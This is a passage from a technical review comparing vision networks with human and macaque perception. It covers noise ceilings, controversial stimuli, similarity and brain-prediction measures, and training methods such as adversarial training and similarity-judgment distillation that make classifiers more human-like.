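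Measured agreement also depends on how difficult the images are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped distorted images by how far each distortion lowered people's accuracy, instead of by the type of distortion. In the hardest group people did no better than chance, so those images provide little information about human vision. In the two middle groups, networks that answer questions about images in words were the most consistently human-like, but no network came close to the level of agreement between people. The comparison between convolutional networks and transformers changed with difficulty, although the paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other on which did better on the harder images.

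### Noise ceilings

People disagree with one another, so 100% agreement with them is not a reasonable target. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this disagreement. Suppose ten people classify each image, and for every image eight of them give the same answer. A model that always gives the majority's answer will match 80% of people's answers, and no model that gives one answer per image can do better.

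Researchers usually estimate a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they predict each person's answer from the majority of the other nine. For the upper bound, they include the person's own answer in the vote, which makes the prediction slightly too easy in small groups. The two bounds differ most when people are evenly split. If five people say "frog" and five say "lion", the other nine always favor the answer the person didn't give, five to four, so the lower bound for that image is 0%. All ten votes together produce a tie, which counts as half, so the upper bound is 50%.

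A noise ceiling is higher than the agreement between two individuals because a majority vote averages out individual differences. In the example with eight people on one side, two people picked at random agree 64% of the time. A network that matched the average person 70% of the time would agree with people more than they agree with each other but still be ten points below the ceiling, so how well it appears to perform depends on which comparison a researcher uses.

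The same idea applies to brain recordings, where a neuron's response varies each time an animal sees the same picture. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses recordings from two macaques that saw 100 test images about 30 times each. Among the more reliable recording sites, which were about half of the total in each monkey, the median noise ceiling was 0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for the other. A correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual responses would be about 85% of the first ceiling and 72% of the second.

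### Controversial stimuli

If two networks give the same answers to nearly every test image, people's answers can't show which network is more like them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore search for images on which the networks disagree. In the simplest version, a program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until one network classifies the image as a 3 and the other as a 7, both with high confidence. A person's answer can't match both, so each image is evidence against at least one of the networks. Unlike an adversarial attack, the search doesn't need a correct label in advance.

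Golan and colleagues used small images of digits and CIFAR-10 classes. When an ordinary network and a robust one disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust network. When both networks were robust, people often couldn't recognise the images. As with fooling images, it is then unclear what a standard classifier should have answered.

### Four robust networks and 60 people

Reznik and colleagues avoided unrecognisable images by searching among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator that had learned from ImageNet photographs. It makes a picture from a list of 128 numbers and a mixture of classes. The search program tries 22 candidates at a time and moves towards those with the lowest loss:

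loss = −log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

Here p₁(A | x) is the probability the first network assigns to class A for image x, and p₂(B | x) is the probability the second assigns to class B. The loss approaches zero only when both probabilities approach one.

The researchers ran this search for all six pairings of four leading robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers. They used eight classes, including lion, golden retriever and race car, giving 56 ordered pairs. They kept three images for each combination of network pairing and ordered class pair, for a total of 1,008 (6 × 56 × 3). The 60 participants judged 168 images each, with no time limit. For each image, they chose between the two networks' labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

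The last column of the table gives the lower bound of the noise ceiling, which is how often a participant's answer matched the majority answer of the other participants.

| Networks and answers | Agreement with people | Noise ceiling, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Four networks, on images targeting them | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same, only answers people were certain of | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |
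| 17 other robust networks, on all images | 60.7–73.2% | 85.9% |

The four networks agreed with people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time even on images that all ten people classified alike, so human uncertainty doesn't explain the low scores. When Reznik and colleagues also took into account how confident people and networks were, the two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, slightly better than chance. The two transformers did no better than chance on this measure.

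The researchers chose these images to produce disagreement, which keeps the four networks' average agreement near 50%, but a network with human-like categories could still have scored far higher. In the simulation mentioned earlier, the simulated participants' choices followed one network's probabilities, with about as much variation as real people showed. That network agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on images targeting it.

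The simulation doesn't remove every asymmetry. The search targeted each network's particular weaknesses, but nobody can search a person's visual system in the same way, and such a search might expose weaknesses in people too. The results for networks that the search did not target are therefore important. On images made for other pairs, the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. The 17 further networks averaged 67.3%, well below the 81.3% agreement between participants.

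The 17 networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so robust networks don't seem to share a single non-human way of classifying these images. Their agreement with people was not significantly correlated with network size, clean accuracy or robust accuracy (the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). A moderate relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 17, but there is no sign of a strong one.

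Reznik and colleagues attribute the result to the adversarial training objective, which rewards stable answers close to the training photographs but doesn't directly constrain the boundary between lions and dogs further away. Their evidence covers eight classes and networks trained for one perturbation budget. It also comes from unusual pictures, so it doesn't show how often these networks would disagree with people about ordinary photographs.

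### Similarity of representations

Two observers can give the same answers but differ in which objects they treat as similar. Representational similarity analysis measures how closely a network and a brain region agree on these similarities. Researchers record how each responds to the same set of images, then compute the distance between its responses to every pair of images, usually as 1 minus the correlation between the two responses. The score is the correlation between the network's distances and the brain region's.

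A small made-up example has three images:

| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cat and truck | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dog and truck | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.95. The method doesn't require matching individual units with individual neurons, so it works even if the brain and the network store the information in very different forms.

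Odd-one-out judgments allow a similar comparison without a brain scanner. People see three objects and pick the one that fits least well with the other two. The network's choice is the object left over after pairing the two with the smallest distance between them. In the example, both would pick the truck. Random guessing gives 33% agreement.

This task is easy to run with many people, but each choice shows only which pair is closest. If the network's three distances were 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71, it would still pick the truck, even though it hardly distinguished the objects. People can also use what they know about the objects, for example by grouping a violin with a drum because both are instruments. High agreement therefore suggests that a network organises objects as people do, but not that it detects them by the same visual features.

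Both methods also depend heavily on the choice of images, as manifold dimension does on the starting points of the search. A set of cats and trucks may show close agreement that would disappear with 50 breeds of dog. Very different networks can also get similar scores. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, used 62 images to compare nine network designs with activity in the human inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region important for recognising objects. After training on images and some fitting to the brain data, all nine matched the region well, so the measure is little help in identifying which design is most like the brain.

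### Maps of the evidence

Researchers can also compare which parts of an image people and networks rely on. For people, they can cover parts of a picture and see when recognition fails, or ask participants to mark the regions that matter. For a network, they can measure how much each region affects its score. Each method gives a map of the image, and the correlation between the human and network maps is a measure of agreement. *MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa et al., 2025) proposes a framework of this kind that uses masked images to compare human and network explanations.

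Such maps can expose a shortcut that accuracy does not reveal, such as recognising horses by a watermark in the corner of the picture. But a map shows only where the evidence is. If a person and a network both rely on a cat's back, the person may be using its outline and the network the fine texture of the fur. Some agreement also arises because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. A fair test should check whether the network's map matches the human map for the same picture better than human maps for other pictures.

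Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann note that some popular methods of visualising a network's evidence turned out to be misleading. Low agreement between humans and a network may therefore result from the visualisation method rather than the network.

### Predicting brain activity

Researchers also test whether a network's internal outputs can predict the activity of a brain. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks partly in this way. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* describes the steps for recordings from monkeys:

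1. Give the network the images that the monkeys saw, and record the outputs of one layer.
2. Reduce these outputs to 300 numbers per image.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from those numbers.
4. Test the formula on images not used for fitting, and correlate the predicted responses with the real ones.
5. Take the median correlation across the neurons in each visual area.

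Linear prediction is a lenient test because the fitted formula can give a weight near zero to anything in the network that doesn't resemble the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who had watched short video clips. The best networks matched or exceeded the level at which one brain predicts another in almost all visual regions when tested by linear prediction, but not when tested by representational similarity, which involved no fitting.

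A network has an advantage over another person's brain scan as a predictor, because the scan contains measurement noise and the network's outputs do not. A network can therefore exceed the brain-to-brain level without being more like a person's brain than another brain is. Höfling and colleagues also found that networks with very different designs and training scored almost the same.

A stricter proposed test uses the similarities among the brain's visual regions. Each region resembles some regions more closely than others, and this pattern is much the same from person to person. A network layer that really corresponds to a region should show the same pattern of similarity to the other regions. Even top-ranked networks often failed this test.

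Small changes to an image can also reveal differences between networks that predict responses to ordinary images equally well. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) examines how much such changes alter the predicted response. It reports brain-like directions of sensitivity in models built on robust networks, but not in those built on standard ones. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that high prediction scores on natural images don't show whether a network works the way the brain does.

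### Prediction in both directions

If a network works like the brain, brain activity should also predict what happens inside the network. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) introduces a test of this.

The direction of prediction matters. Suppose a network has 100 units, ten of which behave exactly like ten recorded neurons, while the other 90 respond to faint patterns that affect none of the neurons. The network predicts every neuron perfectly, because the formula can leave out the 90 extra units. But the neurons can predict only ten of the network's 100 units. By the usual test, this network would be a perfect model of the brain, although most of what it computes has no counterpart there.

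Muzellec and Kar used recordings from the IT cortex of macaques. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the images included 1,320 natural or natural-looking pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces, and 300 drawings, outlines and other variations. The networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. However, networks that predicted the neurons' responses well often contained units whose own responses could not be predicted from the neurons.

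Noisy recordings or a small sample of neurons might produce such a gap, so the researchers made the same comparison between monkeys. Prediction from one monkey to another worked about equally well in both directions, which is good evidence that the asymmetry reflects a real difference between the networks and the IT cortex. Other brain regions might still compute what the unpredictable units compute.

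The units whose activity could be predicted from neurons also seem more relevant to behaviour. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), the best-predicted units were better than the worst-predicted ones at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart. The poorly predicted units may still help the network classify. Some of them might respond to the useful but non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues studied, but the test can't establish this because it measures whether neurons share a signal, not how fragile the signal is.

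### Different rankings, different claims

These measures often give conflicting results about the same networks, or about the effect of the same change. The last row of the table comes from Dodaro's *CIAN Seminars* (2026), an account of a talk by Muzellec.

| Networks or change | By one measure | By another |
|---|---|---|
| CORnet-S | Leading score on Brain-Score when its designers introduced it | No better than a ResNet-50 on error consistency |
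| Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images | Far more accurate than people on distorted images | Low error consistency with people |
| Stronger adversarial training | Higher shape bias, so closer to people | Less accurate on distorted images |
| Higher robust accuracy among 17 robust networks | More stable under attack | No clear gain in agreement on controversial stimuli |
| Larger networks, or training for a single task | Predict neurons better | Neurons predict their units less well |

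The third row comes from the 2021 tests, in which rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by 50%. Averaging such scores into one "human-likeness" figure would hide the conflict between the measures, and the result would depend on how much weight each one got.

The choice of measure should depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a network will work in fog or with a poor camera, the right test is accuracy on images with those distortions, and similarity to people is irrelevant. Error consistency is more suitable for testing whether people can anticipate where a network will fail. High error consistency isn't always desirable, though. A radiologist who checks a network's diagnoses can catch more of its mistakes if the two tend to fail on different images.

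Representational similarity and odd-one-out judgments are suited to testing claims about how a network groups things. Such claims matter for an image search that should return pictures people find alike. One-way prediction is enough to forecast how neurons will respond to a new image. Höfling and colleagues likewise distinguish a useful tool for predicting the brain from a model of how it works.

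According to the weak form of the thesis discussed earlier, a classifier's answer should change only when people's considered judgment does. Controversial stimuli are the most direct of these tests for that claim. They compare human and machine answers where ordinary test images are uninformative, and Reznik and colleagues gave people as long as they wanted to decide. Attacks within a budget are still necessary because a search for disagreements between two networks can miss a weakness they share.

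The strong form is harder to test because it allows a classifier to use only the features that people use. Comparing answers can't establish this, since a network can reach the same answers from different evidence. Similarity scores and predicting brain activity from the network can't establish it either, because the network may contain the human features and many others. Predicting the network's units from brain activity comes closest, since it can reveal features that the network has and the brain lacks. But even if brain activity predicted every unit, the network might rely on features that people don't notice, because neurons can respond to patterns that never affect what a person reports seeing.

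## Training models towards human perception

Most ways of measuring agreement with people can also serve as training targets. For example, if a network groups objects differently from people, a designer can reward it for matching human judgments. Other methods use no data from people and only build in an assumption about human vision. A network usually improves on whatever its training rewards, so tests of other properties are more informative, especially tests of whether the network becomes harder to attack.

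### Adversarial training as an assumption about people

Adversarial training uses attacked images to teach a network to ignore perturbations that people ignore. The designer chooses these perturbations, which gives the network one piece of information about human perception. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, call this a prior, meaning an assumption about which features the network should learn. Convolutional networks have a similar built-in assumption, that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture.

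To find out what features adversarial training produces, Engstrom and colleagues looked at R(x), the outputs of a network's second-to-last layer for an image x. They took two photographs, x₁ and x₂, and adjusted the pixels of the first to minimise

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the picture still looked like x₁ when its outputs closely matched those for x₂, but with an adversarially trained one, it came to look like x₂. It did so even when the search started from noise, or when x₂ showed a kind of object that was missing from the training images. The researchers couldn't closely match the robust network's outputs until they raised the limit on the size of δ far above the one used in training. Training on small perturbations had therefore changed how the network responded to large ones.

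They also adjusted pictures to raise a single output. This mostly produced patterns meaningless to people in the ordinary network, but it produced recognisable features in the robust one, where a given output produced the same kind of feature whatever the starting picture. The evidence is mostly example pictures, but Feather and colleagues' tests with human judges, described earlier, also found that adversarial training makes such images easier to recognise.

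### Why robust networks have meaningful gradients

The gradient for a class (the effect of each pixel on the class's score) looks like static in an ordinary network but tends to follow the object in a robust one. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) describes repeatedly changing a photograph to raise its score for another class. This usually gives a grainy version of the original with an ordinary network, but a picture that resembles the new class with an adversarially trained one. Meaningful gradients are not unique to adversarial training, since Kaur and colleagues found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

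Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. They treat natural photographs as points on a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. A small change along the surface turns one natural-looking picture into another, while a change at right angles to it adds something that photographs don't contain. They measure how much of a classifier's sensitivity lies off the surface:

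ρ = E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ]

Here f is the score for a class, u is random noise, and u_off is the part of the noise at right angles to the surface. They prove that for very small noise, ρ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. If a gradient has a length of 3 along the surface and 4 off it, the share is 16/25, or 64%. If training reduces the length off the surface from 4 to 1 and leaves the other length unchanged, the share falls to 1/10, or 10%, and the gradient mostly describes a change from one natural-looking picture to another.

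It isn't obvious why robust training should have this effect, since it penalises sensitivity in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the classification loss counteracts this penalty, but only in directions along which the training photographs vary. The network needs some sensitivity in those directions to tell the classes apart, while sensitivity in other directions doesn't help. If the penalty is too strong, it removes useful sensitivity as well, which Srinivas and colleagues call excessive robustness.

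This is a better explanation of why the gradients resemble parts of photographs than of why they would match the features people use. Srinivas and colleagues assume that a gradient looks meaningful if it highlights the parts of an image that carry information about the class, but the grass behind a cow carries such information, and so does some fine detail that people overlook. They also judged how meaningful gradients were by comparing them with the gradients of image generators, which is only a substitute for asking people.

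### Training for the gradients directly

If robust networks have meaningful gradients, perhaps training a network to have meaningful gradients would make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a term to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ_c [ 1 − cos( ∇f_c(x), g_c(x) ) ]

For each class c, ∇f_c(x) is the network's gradient at the image x, and g_c(x) is a direction that should make the image look more like that class. The cosine between them is 1 when they point the same way. The simplest way to get g_c(x) is to choose one training image of class c and subtract x from it. A better way is to use a diffusion model, which can estimate both how to make x a more typical image of class c and how to make it a more typical image in general. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives a direction specific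 to the class.

This training uses no attacked images and no human judgments. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one photograph per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
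| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Robustness improves greatly, but clean accuracy falls by about 15 points. Even pointing the gradients at one arbitrary photograph per class helped a great deal, so the target directions evidently don't have to be very realistic. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion version had higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training.

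However, meaningful gradients don't guarantee robustness. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) cites a 2020 experiment in which training against a weak attacker produced meaningful gradients but little or no robustness. This may be because a gradient's direction shows which changes raise a score but not how fast they raise it. If the score rises steeply enough, a small step in a meaningful direction can still change the model's answer.

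### Using robust networks to control neurons

Using a network to change brain activity is a stricter way to compare it with the brain than using it to predict that activity. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from face-responsive areas of the IT cortex in two macaques. They fitted linear formulas that predicted the neurons' responses from an ordinary ResNet-50 and from an adversarially trained one. Both networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

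The researchers then chose five recording sites and ten photographs. They used each network to make 11 versions of every photograph, designed to raise or lower a site's activity in steps. In the first monkey, the average correlation between intended and actual activity was 0.86 for the robust network's images and 0.47 for the ordinary network's. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network's images emphasised the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's emphasised local texture such as hair and fur.

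*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince et al., 2026) explains how two networks can predict a neuron's responses equally well but differ greatly in how well they control them. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, which varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 1. A second, fine-grained feature has a standard deviation of 0.01. If a formula fitted to predict the neuron's response gives the coarse feature the correct weight of 1 but wrongly gives the fine one a weight of 3, its predictions are typically off by 0.03. But a program that uses these weights to change the picture will change the fine feature three times as much as the coarse one, even though the fine feature has no effect on the neuron.

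On this account, part of the failure comes from the fitted formula rather than the network. The robust network may have an advantage because it responds less to fine detail, so the formula has fewer useless features to put weight on. This lower sensitivity would still be a similarity to the brain, but a narrower one than sharing the brain's features in general.

Gaziv and colleagues had earlier used robust networks to change what people report seeing. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), they also used perturbed images to control chosen sites in the IT cortex. In 2022, Chong Guo and colleagues used the same technique to attack the responses of individual IT neurons in monkeys, and found them about as sensitive to small perturbations as units in adversarially trained networks. People's answers are far more stable,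 perhaps because they depend on many neurons at once. If so, copying the responses of single neurons may not be enough to copy human robustness.

### Straighter paths through a video

Another similarity concerns video. Suppose a white dot crosses a black screen in a straight line at a constant speed, landing on a new pixel in each frame. Each step turns one pixel off and another on, so the path through the space of pixel values bends sharply, with an angle of 120 degrees between one step and the next. If a system recorded the dot's position instead, the path would be straight, with an angle of zero.

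In 2019 Olivier Hénaff and colleagues found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in pixel values, which might help people predict what comes next. *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2026; first reported in 2023) measured the same property in networks. The path's curvature is the average angle between vₜ and vₜ₊₁, where xₜ is a layer's output for frame t and vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁ is the step from the previous frame.

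Ordinary image classifiers made the paths more curved than they were in the pixels. Adversarially trained classifiers always made them straighter than their ordinary counterparts did, and most made them straighter than they were in the pixels. Among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, those that reduced curvature more were also more accurate under attack. The robust network's confidence in the correct class also varied less from frame to frame. Straightness may not cause this stability, since a network that responds little to small changes should also respond little to the difference between successive frames.

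The effect depends on the task and the kind of training. Networks trained to withstand blur, noise and similar damage did not straighten videos in the same way. Neither did adversarially trained segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to an object. This makes sense because their output has to follow each movement in the picture. Harrington and colleagues also tested VOneNet, whose first stage is modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. It withstands attacks better than a standard network, but its later layers made the paths more curved. They conclude that the straight paths result from adversarial training rather than from robustness itself.

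### Training on similarity judgments

Direct methods include human data in the loss. The most developed example is *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), published in Nature in November 2025. They argue that networks capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones. An ordinary network may place a lizard near plants because of its colour and texture, while people group it with other animals.

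The human data are odd-one-out choices for 1,854 objects. There are too few of these to retrain a large network, so the researchers first made a teacher that imitates people and then used it to produce as much data as they needed:

1. Take SigLIP, a large network trained on images with text, and keep its parameters fixed. Learn a linear transformation of its outputs so that similar objects, according to people, get similar outputs.
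2. Use the transformed outputs to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters. Draw ten million sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each set, record the probability that the teacher gives to each pair of being the most similar.
4. Train other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters.

A network's probability for a pair depends on the similarities S of all three pairs:

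q(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [ exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk) ]

With similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The teacher learns to match the spread of people's choices, not only the most common one, so it can pass on how uncertain people are.

The transformation raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the noise ceiling of 66.7%. The researchers collected new judgments from 473 people to test the students. The next table gives agreement on sets of three objects from very different categories, where guessing gives 33%. As a control, some students learned from the original SigLIP, without the human judgments.

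| Student network | Before | Trained on the original SigLIP | Trained on the human-like teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| Small SigLIP, trained with text | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

The human judgments matter, since every student did best with the human-like teacher. But nearly two thirds of the ViT-B's gain appeared without them, so comparing only the first and last columns would exaggerate their effect. The improvement was smaller on sets from a single category, where one student did not improve at all.

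The students also improved on tasks for which no human judgments had been collected. When each class had only one labelled example, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Researchers often call these photographs "natural adversarial examples", but they are unaltered, so the result is little evidence of robustness to perturbations within a budget. In the same comparison, an adversarially trained ViT-B scored 8.8% on ImageNet-A, while an ordinary one scored 11.3%. Results on corrupted images and on drawings or sculptures were mixed, and the SigLIP students got slightly worse.

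In *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2023), Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relationship between alignment with people and learning from few examples. Models with high or low alignment learned better than those in between. Similarly, an adviser who is always wrong about yes-or-no questions is as useful as one who is always right, because we can reverse the answers, while one who is right half the time is useless. Highly aligned models were also more robust to natural adversarial examples and changes in the data. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is often sufficient for learning well from little data, but not necessary.

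### Training on the regions people use

Thomas Fel and colleagues (2022) trained networks using maps of the parts of a picture that people found most useful for recognising the object. Players marked these parts in an online game. During training, the researchers computed the network's own map from its gradients and added a penalty to the usual classification loss for differences from the human map at several levels of detail. They call this penalty the neural harmonizer.

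Fel and colleagues found that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, their maps became less like people's. But harmonised networks improved on both accuracy and agreement with the human maps. The trade-off therefore seems to come from how researchers usually train networks rather than from the task of recognising ImageNet's classes.

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) then examined attacks on these networks. As ordinary networks became more accurate, successful attacks needed larger changes to the pixels, but those changes had less to do with the features people use. Attacks on harmonised networks were easier to detect and affected features that matter to people. Such attacks are less useful to someone who wants to fool the network unnoticed, but they may still succeed, so this result is different from high robust accuracy.

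### Training on human disagreement

Standard labels give every picture a single correct class, even if people find it ambiguous. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and trained networks to predict how those labels were distributed. The loss is

loss = −Σ_c p(c) · log q(c)

where p(c) is the share of people who chose class c and q(c) is the network's probability for it. Suppose 70% of people see a cat in a blurry picture and 30% see a dog. A network that gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1% has a loss of 1.39, while one that gives 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.61. With the single label "cat", the overconfident network would have had the lower loss.

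Networks trained this way had more human-like uncertainty, classified images from other datasets better and were more robust to adversarial attacks. However, the experiments predate AutoAttack, and tests with earlier attacks often overestimated robustness. Also, if everyone calls a picture a dog, its label is the same as before, so the network can still use any pattern that predicts the label, even one too faint for people to notice. The method probably matters most near the boundaries between classes, where people hesitate.

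### Training on neural recordings

Joel Dapello and colleagues used recordings from the IT cortex of six macaques. They trained a network both to classify objects and to make the responses of one layer more similar to those of the recorded neurons. They tested that similarity on animals whose recordings they had not used in training. Networks that matched the IT cortex better also agreed better with human behaviour and were more robust to attacks.

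These gains carried over to pictures in a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings. This is a serious limit, because it suggests the network learned something about particular categories instead of a general way of processing images. Dapello and colleagues call for larger sets of recordings, which would at least show whether the limit comes from the method or the amount of data.

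It is also unclear which property of the brain provides the robustness. Shao, Ren and colleagues cite similar gains from matching human brain data, and discuss the idea that people are robust because they rely on coarse detail, which small perturbations barely affect. But in 2023 Ajay Subramanian and colleagues found that people recognise objects mainly from a narrow band of detail between the coarsest and the finest. Networks used a band two to four times as wide. Adversarial training made networks more robust but widened the band further, making them less like people in this respect.

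### Changing what the network is shown

Humans also learn to see from different images than networks do. Newborns see blurred, faint images with little colour, and their vision sharpens over years. Researchers have used measurements of sharpness, colour sensitivity and contrast sensitivity from birth to age 25 to design a training schedule that alters images to match each stage of development. The schedule therefore relies on data about human eyesight in general, not about particular images. Networks trained this way relied much more on shape, came closer to human accuracy on distorted images and were more resistant to adversarial attacks.

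Blur may help even without a schedule. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* reports that networks trained on a mixture of clear and blurred images predicted brain responses better and were more sensitive to shape. The *Ecological Vision Hypothesis* (Tong and Jang, 2026) contrasts people's robustness to noise, blur and hidden parts with the failures of networks trained on large image collections. *Better Models Through Worse Images* (Parde, Zhao and Tong, 2026) investigates which kinds of degraded training images make convolutional networks more like people. If these explanations are right, part of the difference between people and networks comes from training networks on unusually clear photographs.

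### Generative classifiers

A standard classifier learns only what separates the classes. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and then asks which class best accounts for the picture. By Bayes' rule,

p(class | image) ∝ p(image | class) · p(class)

Priyank Jaini and colleagues (2024) turned text-to-image models into classifiers of this kind. Their program adds noise to a photograph and has the model remove it several times, each time with a different description, such as "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog". The program then chooses the description that gave the most accurate reconstruction. According to Reznik and colleagues' summary, these classifiers had a human-like shape bias, nearly human accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image and errors much like people's.

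Text-to-image models get their human information from the captions in their training data, and nobody trained them to match human judgments of pictures. The change of objective is probably not the only reason for the result, since these models also learn from very large collections and from noisy images. But Golan and colleagues had already found, using small images, that generative and hybrid classifiers predicted people's responses to controversial stimuli better than standard classifiers did.

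A classifier trained with a generative objective can still disagree with people. Binary-ABS, for example, is a generative classifier, but it did badly on the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered.

### Gains that do not carry over

The table compares the methods. A dash in the last column means that the main results don't include attacks within a perturbation budget.

| Method | Human information | Main improvements | Robustness to small attacks |
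|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Assumption that people ignore small changes | Recognisable features, control of neurons, straighter video paths | Large gain |
| Gradient training (Ganz and colleagues) | None | Meaningful gradients | Large gain, even under AutoAttack |
| Similarity judgments (Muttenthaler and colleagues) | Odd-one-out choices | Human-like grouping, learning from one example, difficult photographs | – |
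| Evidence maps (Fel and colleagues) | Regions that people marked | Agreement on regions, accuracy | Attacks become easier to notice |
| Human label distributions (Peterson and colleagues) | Disagreement about each picture | Human-like uncertainty, accuracy on other collections | Gain under older attacks |
| Neural recordings (Dapello and colleagues) | None directly, since the data come from macaques | Agreement with human behaviour | Gain, but not for new kinds of object |
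| Developmental schedule | Measurements of eyesight from birth to 25 | Reliance on shape, accuracy on distorted images | Gain |
| Generative classifiers (Jaini and colleagues) | Captions | Shape bias, human-like errors | – |

The sizes of the gains in the last column can't be compared, because the studies used different networks, images and attacks. Adversarial training has by far the strongest evidence, but Reznik and colleagues showed with controversial stimuli that it doesn't ensure human-like categories.

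*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examined the opposite question, whether networks that are more like people are harder to attack. Across many varied models, average alignment with human vision was only weakly correlated with accuracy under AutoAttack, though some individual alignment tests predicted it strongly. The average hides this difference because it combines tests of very different things. An odd-one-out test, for example, can show that a network groups a violin with a drum, as people do, but it doesn't measure whether the network's answer changes when an attacker alters every pixel by a few brightness steps.
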